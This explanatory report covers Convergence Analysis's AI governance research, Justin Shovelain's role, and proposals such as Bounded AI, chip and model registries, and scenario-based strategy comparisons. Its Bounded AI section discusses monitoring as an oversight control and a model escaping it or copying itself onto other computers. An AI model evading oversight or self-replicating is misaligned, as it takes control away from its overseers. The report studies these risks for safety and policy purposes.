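# Convergence Analysis's AI governance work since 2023 and Justin Shovelain's role in it

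## What did Convergence Analysis become after 2023, and what was Justin Shovelain's part?

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit think tank that works on existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Since 2023, most of its research has been about what governments and AI developers should do before the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that affects society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In principle, either could arrive without the other, because TAI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities.

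### From a collaboration to an institute

Convergence began as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, a period that *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) dates to 2017–2021. The two founders worked with collaborators on strategy for reducing existential risk, published some of their results on the EA Forum and LessWrong (two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk), and advised groups such as Lionheart Ventures. They had a legal entity from 2018, according to the non-profit database Cause IQ. Between 2021 and 2023 they prepared to set up a proper research institution and built a larger team. On 7 March 2024 they relaunched Convergence as an institute for AI scenario and governance research.

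The relaunch enlarged the organisation's work but also narrowed it mostly to existential risk strategy. According to the tax data in Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, the organisation spent $284,500 on existential risk strategy in 2023, $113,600 on modelling cooperation between AI developers and $86,400 on pandemic defence. Existential risk strategy was therefore a little under 60% of programme spending. In 2024 it was 93%, or $701,434 of $756,692, according to the tax return republished by Siviq, a website that collects the filings of US charities.

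The institute divided its work into three programmes. It calls its scenario research AI Clarity. Scenario planning means testing strategies against several plausible futures instead of forecasting a single one. Kristoffersson and Cheng described a two-step procedure. Researchers first identify paths to catastrophe, pick out the parameters that differ between them, and combine those parameters into further scenarios. Then they collect proposed strategies and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. The team began with futures in which TAI arrives in less than 15 years.

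The second programme, AI Governance, began with the criticism that dozens of people had publicly called for AI policies, but few had studied whether a given policy was feasible, whether it would reduce risk, or what side effects it would have. The team wrote long reports on individual proposals, such as registries of AI chips and AI models, and compared regulation in the United States, China and the European Union. AI Awareness covered public outreach, mainly through Christopher DiCarlo's book *Building a God* and the podcast *All Thinks Considered*.

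Convergence Analysis counted 20 articles for 2024 in its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025. AI Clarity produced ten articles and reports, totalling more than 170 pages, and AI Governance produced nine, totalling more than 300. Kristoffersson and Cheng had promised to publish, within three months of the relaunch, a report on the organisation's own strategic plan for reducing existential risk from TAI, but no such report appears among the outputs in the review.

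### Staff, money and current status

Kristoffersson and Cheng counted ten people in March 2024. The review gives eight at the start of that year and nine at the end, spread over the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal. Legally, they seem to have worked as contractors, since the 2024 return shows no employees and its largest expense is $661,173 in "team fees".

Convergence Analysis budgeted $950,000 for 2024, including $768,000 for salaries and associated costs and $77,000 for Threshold 2030, a conference on the economics of AI. Its tax return shows actual expenses of $978,010 and revenue of $964,890. Revenue was nearly three times the 2023 figure of $336,147, when the organisation ran a deficit of about $332,000.

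Its largest named funder in 2024 was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. By Convergence Analysis' account, FLI gave $280,000 under a call for research on the concentration of power and $77,000 for the conference. Earlier funders paid $300,000 they had already committed, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $87,000, and new individual donors gave $50,000. Grantable's *Convergence Analysis*, a compilation of grants from tax filings, has a different list for 2020–2024. The largest funders there are Founders Pledge, with $701,000 in five grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $320,000. Both pass on other donors' money, which may be why neither appears in the review. Grantable also lists $77,116 from the Foresight Institute, almost exactly the sum that the review attributes to FLI for the conference. Either one institute passed on the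 other's money or one of the records has the wrong name.

In March 2025 the organisation announced that its funding would run out in June. It asked for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. The June date roughly fits its tax return, which shows $422,437 in cash at the end of 2024, a little under six months of its projected 2025 budget of $875,000. But it had also raised $200,000 in January and February, which should have covered almost three more months. Part of the cash was probably committed already, perhaps to the cooperation and pandemic projects. These look like separate groups within the same legal entity, because the return lists $55,258 in "sponsee fees", exactly what the two projects spent.

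It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded. The latest publication found is a post by Shovelain on AI arms races, dated 15 May 2025. According to Cause IQ, California still listed the charity's registration as current on 16 July 2025, so the legal entity still existed after the June date, but this doesn't show that research continued.

### What Shovelain did

Convergence Analysis named Shovelain President of the Board in the officer lists of its 2022 and 2023 returns, as reproduced by Siviq, and the 2023 return lists him as working 40 hours a week. The 2024 return lists him, with his name misspelled, as "President & CEO", but it also lists Kristoffersson as CEO, as in earlier years, so "President of the Board" is the safer description. On his LessWrong profile, Shovelain calls himself a co-founder and researcher. He has degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics, and previously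 worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

Shovelain's profile shows five posts in 2023, none in 2024, when the relaunched institute produced most of its governance research, and three in 2025. According to the bylines on LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page, his colleagues Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon wrote the overview of AI regulation, Cheng wrote the chip registry report, and Corin Katzke wrote the introduction to scenario planning. Shovelain signed six of the 15 posts on that page, and none of his six is about regulation. The Justin who co-wrote the Threshold 2030 report is Justin Bullock, a senior researcher who also edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

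Bylines can understate a founder's role, since a full-time board president may choose projects, comment on drafts and raise money without signing anything. But the public evidence of strategic leadership in 2024 also points to Deric Cheng. The Org's career profile, *Deric Cheng*, credits him with designing the organisation's theory of change and high-level strategy and with managing the relaunch. Kristoffersson and Cheng signed the announcement without Shovelain.

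Shovelain's own writing is mostly about how to design AI systems and conduct safety research. "Keep humans in the loop" (April 2023) is about keeping people involved in the decisions of automated systems. In "Aligning AI by optimizing for 'wisdom'" (June 2023), he and McKernon proposed wisdom as a target for alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims match what people want. "The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research" (July 2023) is about the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A common worry about this research is that understanding a model better can also help a developer make it more powerful.

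The March 2025 post "Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions" returns to Goodhart's law, which Shovelain had drawn causal diagrams of with Jeremy Gillen in 2022. The law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it, as when a school judged on test scores teaches to the test. The post sorts forms of the law by the three features in its title. The same problem comes up in his most policy-relevant post from this period, on what he and a colleague call Bounded AI.

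### Bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz Bagiński (2025) asks what options would remain if nobody manages to pause or greatly slow AI development, and nobody finds out in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. Shovelain is listed second on the post. According to the credit line, Bagiński did the writing and supplied most of the ideas, while Shovelain helped develop them.

The proposal borrows researcher Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem, in which AI is dangerous when its effects on the world have no known upper limit and nobody can interrupt them. If we cannot make such a system safe, we can instead build a weaker one that is still worth having. Bounded AI is strong enough to be very useful in a chosen domain but kept too limited elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Its effects must also obey constraints within that domain.

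Bagiński pictures a space with one dimension for each capability an AI system might have. Some combinations of capabilities are enough to produce large benefits, and others, further out, are enough to cause catastrophe. Bagiński calls the region between these two thresholds the Goldilocks zone. Systems in it are strong in some capabilities and weak in others, so each is useful in some domains and poor in the rest. Bagiński labels as a conjecture the claim that the zone is wide enough to yield the main benefits of superintelligence, and the open questions at the end of the post include whether the zone exists at all. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, which is some reason for doubt. But dyslexia and dyscalculia impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact, which is some reason for hope.

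Because nobody can place a system in this space with certainty, the proposal adds a second layer of protection, the ability to stop the system in time. This leads to four questions about any proposed system: how large its effects can become inside its domain and outside it, and whether people can interrupt them in each case. A system counts as bounded if the answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The larger or less certain the possible effects, the more assurance there must be that people can interrupt them. Bounds should be tighter outside the domain than inside, because operators have less control there.

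The answers describe the whole system of model, tools, filters and human overseers. A model can gain abilities when engineers connect it to tools, and lose some when they monitor its reasoning. External controls like monitoring only work if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them.

The post's first example is a laboratory assistant for drug research. It searches the literature and the internet, chooses where a computational search for new compounds should begin, and then designs and runs tests in glassware or on organoids (miniature organs grown from cells). Two things could go badly wrong. A reaction could damage equipment, or the search could find a drug that scores well on the tests and later proves disastrous, which is Goodhart's law in a laboratory. Sorted by the four questions, Bagiński's safeguards come out roughly like this:

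| | Limits on effects | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** (the laboratory) | The search favours drugs similar to ones already tested and tries them on simulated organs first | A trustworthy outside party, either a person or a non-AI system, assesses every experiment before it runs |
| **Outside the domain** (patients, society, computer networks) | The assistant lacks a good model of human psychology and the engineering skill to copy itself elsewhere | Long animal and human trials come before general use |

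The argument depends mostly on the two missing abilities, because an assistant that cannot persuade people or escape onto other computers has few ways to turn chemical skill into power. But the assistant must also read scientific prose and browse the internet competently. Developers normally produce that fluency by training on enormous amounts of human writing, which also teaches a model how people think and could therefore help it persuade them. Bagiński answers that training for drug research need not include knowledge of politics or society, though he concedes that imposing such restrictions might require some progress in AI governance.

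He also acknowledges that the method has limits. Operators must understand the domain well enough to set the bounds, so they can't use it to hand over all of AI safety research. It is hardest to apply in what he calls high-risk domains, where the capabilities that bring great benefits are difficult to separate from those that do unacceptable damage. He thinks such domains are common, and his examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy.

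### How far the premise carries

Much of the post's technical optimism rests on the state of AI in early 2025. Powerful language models had been available for two years with limited effect on the economy, and Bagiński cited another writer's judgement that they had not yet done anything important. Fitting a model into a real job took a lot of human work. OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses properly. Bagiński inferred from this that general knowledge does not automatically bring mastery of every domain, so developers were getting some boundedness "for free", though he added that this might change soon.

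He said it could happen if models learned to fit themselves into existing systems with little human help, or if someone built infrastructure that made adding a model easy. Slow adoption is a poor safety measure in any case, because it limits what a model has done so far without limiting what it could do.

As a fallback, Bagiński suggests that developers could deliberately shape capabilities once models are no longer bounded by default. The easiest way would be to keep a general-purpose model and leave one dangerous subject, such as cyberattacks, out of its training. That may achieve much less than Bounded AI requires, because a model that keeps getting better at ordinary programming could gain more hacking ability than the omission takes away.

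This difficulty would not defeat the whole idea. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which makes it a high-risk domain by Bagiński's own definition, whereas chemistry and persuasion share fewer skills. A system trained narrowly from the start also differs from a general model with some capabilities removed. Bagiński's proof of concept is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which has removed obstacles in biology and cannot cause an existential catastrophe on its own. The doubt mainly concerns companies that would rather keep a general-purpose product and remove its dangerous capabilities.

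A commenter on LessWrong argued that even if the leading laboratories settled for bounded systems, progress would continue, many other developers would soon be able to build powerful unaligned AI, and one of them would do it. No training method removes this difficulty. The commenter added that a world sensible enough to stop at bounded systems would not be rushing ahead in the first place, and thought that a bounded system should instead aim at a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that keeps anyone from building powerful unaligned AI.

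The authors replied that how people perceive the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available and widely used, and that perhaps someone can change that, though they did not claim it would be easy. This answers the second half of the objection better than the first. Good bounded products might well make a race to AGI less appealing to companies and governments that want the benefits. They do nothing to stop a developer who wants the unbounded system anyway, so the proposal also needs enforceable rules.

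## What did its work on AI regulation find and recommend?

Convergence's governance team began by surveying existing AI regulations. From March 2024 it published reviews of single topics, and at the end of May it collected them in one report, *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024). The report compared the United States, the European Union and China on nine topics: the structure of regulation, safety evaluations, model registries, incident reporting, open-source models, cybersecurity, discrimination, disclosure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Cheng and McKernon thanked four colleagues, not including Shovelain, for extensive edits.

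### Three approaches to regulation

The binding rules in the US, the EU and China covered different things. American companies held about 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US restricted exports of those chips to China and barely regulated the models themselves. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden mostly told federal agencies to write standards and reports. The EU passed a single law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, largely by use. It bans a few uses and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. China issued separate, narrower rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

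Cheng and McKernon inferred from these choices that the US cared most about keeping its technological and military lead over China, the EU about its citizens' rights, and China about social control. This is clearest for China, whose rules explicitly require providers to follow the "correct political direction". The rules are also worded so broadly that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can enforce them more or less as it likes.

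A single law gives developers one clear framework, but legislators may overreach before they understand the field. Narrow rules are easier to write and enforce, but they work poorly for a model that has many uses. China, for example, had already regulated synthetic text in November 2022, but it needed another set of rules within a year of ChatGPT's release.

For safety evaluations, Chinese developers filed a security self-assessment that the public could not read, high-risk systems in the EU had to pass a "conformity assessment", and the US order asked agencies to develop tests. But Cheng and McKernon concluded that the tools for properly evaluating advanced models did not yet exist, so legislators in all three jurisdictions had nothing specific to require. The leading AI companies did nearly all the serious work on such tests, in private and with an obvious conflict of interest. Cheng and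 McKernon therefore wanted more independent evaluators within five years.

Incident reporting was also undeveloped. The AI Act requires developers to track and report serious incidents, including deaths and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. China's draft rules of December 2023 gave organisations one hour to report a severe cybersecurity incident, but did not mention advanced AI models.

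### Model registration in the US, the EU and China

A model registry is a government list on which developers must enter certain AI models, with required information about each. In May 2024 all three governments had some version of one, which Cheng and McKernon described as follows:

| | What developers had to register | What they had to supply | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Algorithms that recommend or generate content for the public | Provider's name, field of use, security self-assessment | Political and social control |
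| **EU** | Systems with high-risk uses | Basic details, such as a contact person | A directory to support the Act's other duties |
| **US** | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Training plans, protection of the model's weights, results of safety tests | Oversight of the most powerful models without slowing them down |

A company that released a chatbot of GPT-4's size that month would have had to register it in China, because the chatbot writes text for the public. In the EU, the company would have had to register it only if it had a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. In the US, the company would have had no duty, because training GPT-4 probably took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. No existing model reached that threshold.

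The comparison leaves out the requirement in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act that providers notify the Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This requirement is much closer to the American approach than the EU's database of high-risk systems is, and its threshold is a tenth of the American one.

### What has changed since May 2024

Cheng and McKernon expected their report to go out of date, and the American part did so first. They had warned that a new president could easily reverse an executive order, and President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the US registration duty. California partly replaced it with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which requires developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold to report critical safety incidents to the state.

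Export policy also loosened in January 2026, when the Trump administration began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, exporters must certify that they sell China less than half as many chips of a given model as they have sold in the US.

The EU has moved in the other direction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models...". Cheng and McKernon thought China might introduce a comprehensive AI law in late 2024, but it did not appear that year.

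### The chip registry

The team first proposed a chip registry, a record of who owns advanced AI chips. Convergence Analysis published the proposal, Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, in April 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, would run the registry. Manufacturers would register their chips, and owners would report every transfer.

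Registering new chips would be fairly easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and BIS would deal with only two or three companies. Tracking resales abroad would be much harder, because the US had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. Cheng proposed expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that failed to report could lose access to American supply chains, including future chips.

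Cheng expected the registry to reduce smuggling and show more clearly who had large amounts of computing power. That information could later support limits on computing power. He also acknowledged that allies would probably object to American surveillance of their companies' purchases. A president could order the registry immediately, but BIS was severely underfunded, and only Congress could give it more money.

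The biggest difficulty is that the easy part of the scheme, identifying Nvidia's first buyer, does little against smuggling. Smuggled chips usually pass through resellers, and a smuggler can file a false report or none. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The threat of exclusion would worry a front company set up for one purchase far less than an established cloud company.

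Cheng considered security features built into chips, but thought they would be difficult to implement and could probably be bypassed, so he did not expect the government to require them soon. In May 2025, however, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. According to CSIS, these might include regular checks of a chip's location. Such checks would not depend on an owner's honesty, but they would have to resist tampering. The bill was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which also argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, it weakens the case for using a registry against China, but not for using one to show governments who could train a dangerous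 model.

### The model registry

Before Convergence proposed a national model registry, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly had called for one in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Convergence then worked out the details with them in a report released in October 2024. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, co-authored the report, and Cuéllar and O’Reilly collaborated on it.

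McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that developers register a model before giving the public access to it. They suggested example thresholds that would exclude every model released before 2024. A developer would have to register a model that met any of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- training used at least 10¹⁴ tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes);
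- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when it runs;
- training used at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has been shown to make dangerous work in it easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

Developers would describe the model's size, training data, general architecture, hardware, security, test results and uses, how open it is, and how they monitor it after release. They would check each entry twice a year. Variants of a model could share one entry as a "family", and developers would make a full new submission only when a variant exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20% in size, computing power or data. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard, because McKernon and colleagues thought the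 science of AI safety was too immature for either.

Enforcement would fall mainly on business customers, who would have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the register, much as American employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The public could look up whether a model was registered, but the rest of the entry would stay confidential. Customers who failed to check and developers who failed to register would be fined, usually a percentage of annual turnover.

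This arrangement can put pressure on a foreign developer that a government could not easily fine, because the developer would lose its business customers. But customers rarely know how much computing power went into a model, so they may not know whether an unregistered model is exempt or illegal. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to solve this by giving large clients a contractual guarantee. That should work for a phone maker buying access from a big AI company, but much less well for someone who downloads a free model.

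Critics of a similar BIS rule objected to its thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) argued that a threshold based on computing power may miss high-performing models. McKernon and colleagues largely agreed. They called their thresholds proxies, expected governments to keep revising them as training became more efficient, and wanted to replace or supplement them with capability tests once good ones existed. Until then, a small, efficient model outside the listed subjects could escape registration even if it was highly capable.

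The two sides disagree more deeply about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) asked BIS to adjust reporting for open-source models so that the rule would not stifle them. McKernon and colleagues thought open models might need stricter rules than closed ones, because nobody can withdraw a model after others have copied it.

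The timing also leaves a gap, because a company could use a powerful model internally for years without registering it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that a model can cause harm before release, through theft or a loss of control during testing, and said governments should eventually look into development as well. They tied registration to release because this would burden developers less and give more accurate information. This is a serious concession on existential risk, because an uncontrollable model would be dangerous wherever it was running.

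### Soft nationalization

Cheng next examined what the US government would do if it came to see advanced AI as a matter of national security. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that the government would gradually take control of AI companies without buying them. They did not recommend any of the measures this would involve.

They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, in four groups:

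- **Management:** the government could monitor a company's daily operations, direct them, or draw its research into government projects.
- **Operations:** it could limit what a company develops, whom it serves, how people use its models and how much computing power it gets.
- **Security:** it could restrict where researchers work and what they publish, and require companies to protect and contain their models.
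- **Finance:** it could buy shares or tax AI profits in a special way.

Each set runs from ordinary regulation to something close to direct government control. The most extreme personnel measure, for example, would require researchers to work for the government. In one scenario, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire hundreds of leading researchers away from American companies by offering enormous salaries. In another, set in 2029, American intelligence agencies learn of a major Chinese breakthrough, and the US government takes more control.

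Cheng and Katzke thought full nationalization unlikely because American policymakers favour private competition, and because companies like Google and Microsoft have built their long-term plans around AI. Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion. Akash, a commenter on LessWrong, replied that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles, resulting in full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it.

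Cheng answered that owning AI is different from controlling it. The US government might want control over cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to the technology, and could get it without taking on a company's commercial business. He also expected policymakers to take several years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and to try many of the softer measures in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect soft measures first, but it does not show that they would be enough for a government that feared losing control of the technology altogether. Cheng acknowledged that total nationalization might still be the eventual outcome.

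The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation in early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic over the military use of AI, which makes the question less hypothetical. The dispute was about use rather than ownership, which fits the forecast, but a single case is little evidence of how far a government would eventually go.

### Did this work influence policy?

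Convergence also counts *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* among its 2024 publications, though work on the anthology began in 2020. Convergence's larger claims are about policy, and three are specific enough to compare with the public record.

Convergence Analysis says that its advice to BIS "directly informed" the bureau's proposed reporting rule for powerful AI models, and credits its model registry report with influencing US regulation. The published report could not have shaped the proposed rule, because BIS published the rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and the report came out in October, criticising it. The 10²⁶ threshold and the list of required information came from Biden's 2023 order. BIS proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues considered too frequent. Unlike their registry, the rule would also have covered training that a company planned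 for the next six months.

Convergence may have advised BIS privately before September, or commented on the rule before the October deadline. The proposed rule does not name Convergence, so the only support for the claim of direct influence is Convergence's own statement. Any later advice had little chance to matter, because BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order it was based on.

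Convergence Analysis's second claim is that the EU put its recommendations and some of its wording into the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells providers how they can comply with the AI Act. Convergence does not identify the passages and offers no evidence beyond its own account. It made the claim in March 2025, when the code was still a draft, and the Commission published the final version that July. Similarities between the code and Convergence's recommendations would be weak evidence of its influence, because Annex XI of the Act already requires providers to document a model's architecture, size and training.

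Convergence Analysis's third claim is that its chip report led to a joint proposal with researchers from three other think tanks (RAND, CNAS and IAPS). It says the proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Michael McCaul, then the committee's chairman, but was later set aside. This claim, too, is supported only by the organisation's own account, and the timing is tight. Cheng's list of posts dates the chip report to 12 April, which leaves at most 18 days for the report to lead to a collaboration and for the group to write a proposal and get it to the committee. Convergence may have shared a draft earlier, or the collaboration may have started before the report was finished.

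## How did it use scenarios to judge strategies for advanced AI?

Convergence's AI Clarity programme tried to judge whole strategies rather than individual policies, which were the focus of its regulatory reports. Strategies are harder to judge because the best one depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how soon TAI will arrive and how difficult it will be to control.

### Scenarios as a complement to forecasts

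*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) argued that forecasts about AI are too unreliable to guide the choice of strategy. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. On yes-or-no questions about AI, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had an error score of 0.207. Perfect foresight would score 0, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. In a tournament on existential risk, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) debated for months, but their views on the risk from AI did not converge.

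The tournament is the weakest part of this evidence. A LessWrong commenter quoted one of the superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who said he hadn't noticed anyone there with substantial expertise in machine learning. The participants' failure to agree may reflect who took part more than the limits of forecasting.

Katzke wanted to use forecasting alongside scenario planning. Scenario planners work out which futures a strategy succeeds or fails in, and forecasters can then focus on how likely those futures are.

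In Katzke's illustration, the scenarios vary by the time until AGI (business as usual, about 20 years, or about 5 years) and the difficulty of making AI safe (optimistic, intermediate, or pessimistic). This gives nine scenarios, few enough to reason through one by one. The combinations matter because the two parameters interact. For example, if safety turns out to be easy, AGI in five years might be better than in 20 because people would get the benefits sooner, even though 20 years sounds safer.

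Katzke's *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, dated April 2024 on LessWrong, built four scenarios from two questions: whether AI systems become agents by default, pursuing goals on their own, and whether they seek power by default. If both happen, ordinary commercial development is dangerous and a strategy has to restrain it. If neither happens, the danger comes mainly from people who misuse AI or deliberately build power-seeking agents, so rules aimed at those people would achieve more.

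This kind of reasoning stops being practical at about four to six parameters. In a study Katzke reviewed, Kilian and colleagues used 14, which produced more than 15 million combinations, and reduced these to four clusters using expert forecasts. Katzke objected that the clusters could be no more accurate than the forecasts behind them. A commenter disagreed, arguing that experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on what would follow if it came early or late. Katzke agreed in principle but said that 14 parameters make 91 pairs, and it was unclear whether experts would agree about enough of them.

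### Three theories of victory

To compare strategies, planners also need to define success. Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, asked people working on AI governance to say how they expected to reach lasting safety. A theory of victory consists of an "endgame" and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI must stay negligible for at least hundreds of years, and humanity must keep its options open. A small constant risk is not enough, since a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63% over a century. The strategy must be plausible and tell people what to do, rather than rely on luck.

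Katzke and Bullock described three candidates:

- **An international moratorium:** governments jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold. They would need effective control over computing power everywhere, although each would have strong reasons to cheat.
- **An "AI Leviathan":** a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could impose it, or several could agree to create it. A mistake in its design might be impossible to correct.
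- **Defensive acceleration:** governments and developers advance protective technologies, such as cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, faster than the technologies that help attackers. Companies have little commercial reason to keep to that order, and it is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will help.

The first two strategies have precedents in nuclear history. Niels Bohr sought international coordination to avoid an arms race, while Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to make other countries disarm. The third has no real nuclear counterpart, because one nuclear weapon cannot defend against another that is already in flight.

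Katzke and Bullock proposed that the Leviathan is not worth building if the first TAI system is more likely to pursue bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. But the chance of bad goals should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30%, and a moratorium has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure. By their test, the Leviathan is not worth building, even though it would have a 70% chance of working if bad goals were the only problem.

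A commenter raised a different problem with the moratorium. As algorithms improve, smaller computers can run dangerous models, so a permanent ban would eventually have to cover laptops and phones. Controlling only data centres might work for 10 or 20 years. If so, a realistic moratorium would give safety researchers more time but would not be a permanent solution.

### How the best strategy changes with the scenario

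Katzke and Bullock did not choose between their three theories. Six months later, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compared three more concrete strategies that roughly correspond to those theories: Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. Under Cooperative Development, regulation and international agreements give responsible developers a lead, which they use to build defences. Under Strategic Advantage, the US or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, openly or in effect, and races to develop aligned TAI first. Global Moratorium halts or greatly slows the most advanced development until it can safely resume.

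The comparison has two parameters. One is the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker, which is closer to this report's definition of AGI than of TAI. The other is the difficulty of alignment on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3 current training methods are enough, at 4–7 experimental methods are enough, and at 8–10 alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The preferred strategies are roughly these:

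| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (1–3)** | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if TAI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Moderate (4–7)** | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
| **Hard (8–10)** | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

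Strategic Advantage comes out ahead if TAI is four years away and the difficulty level is 2. At that level, the winning project can make its system do what its operators want. The main danger is that hostile states or criminals misuse similar systems, and a single well-guarded project limits their access. Four years also leaves little time to negotiate a treaty, and racing has relatively little downside because TAI is close anyway.

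If TAI is still four years away but alignment difficulty is at level 9, nobody knows how to control the system. The winner of the race would be the first to cause a catastrophe, and competition would leave less time to notice the problem, so a moratorium is the better strategy. Strategic Advantage is also the worse choice if alignment is easy but TAI is 25 years away, because it would start an arms race decades early without securing the lead.

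SammyDMartin and two colleagues based these rankings on their own judgement, not on a model. They assumed that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference between them. They recommended a moratorium in the most dangerous scenarios, but thought it the hardest strategy to enact. They also warned that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than the others.

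AI Clarity set out to find strategies that work across all plausible scenarios, but it did not identify one in this comparison. Under uncertainty, it advises starting with Cooperative Development, which is the easiest to change into either of the others. That is reasonable if there is time to change course, but there may not be if advanced AI arrives soon.

CFG, a European think tank, cited Convergence's scenario programme in its own study of AI futures and joined the study group that Convergence had founded. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of a course on AI governance, lists Katzke and Bullock's post as optional reading. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues wrote for IAPS, maps a similar range of strategies.

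### Seven routes to TAI by 2035

Because so much depends on the timeline, Convergence studied it separately. Zershaaneh Qureshi first collected published predictions in *Timelines to Transformative AI*. *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (Qureshi, 2025) then examined how TAI might arrive within ten years. It focused on compute scaling, in which developers train models with more and more computing power, and recursive improvement, in which progress in AI makes further progress easier.

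The most direct form of recursive improvement begins when AI systems can do most of a human researcher's job. A developer runs many copies at once, which help build a more capable generation, and that generation is better at building the next. Sceptics expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, and experiments or other inputs to slow the process down. Qureshi replied that progress could produce TAI by 2035 without accelerating forever, as long as it was fast enough for long enough.

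Five of the seven routes rely on these mechanisms:

- **Straight Path:** compute scaling continues to work, and AI never needs to automate its own research.
- **Rising Tide:** scaling meets a serious obstacle, but useful AI products bring in money that pays for more computing power.
- **New Spark:** scaling stalls, and automated research keeps progress going at about its current speed.
- **New Engine:** scaling stalls, and automated research makes progress faster than before.
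- **Dual Engine:** scaling continues while automated research adds to it.

The other two depend on a new approach to AI development that leads to TAI relatively quickly.

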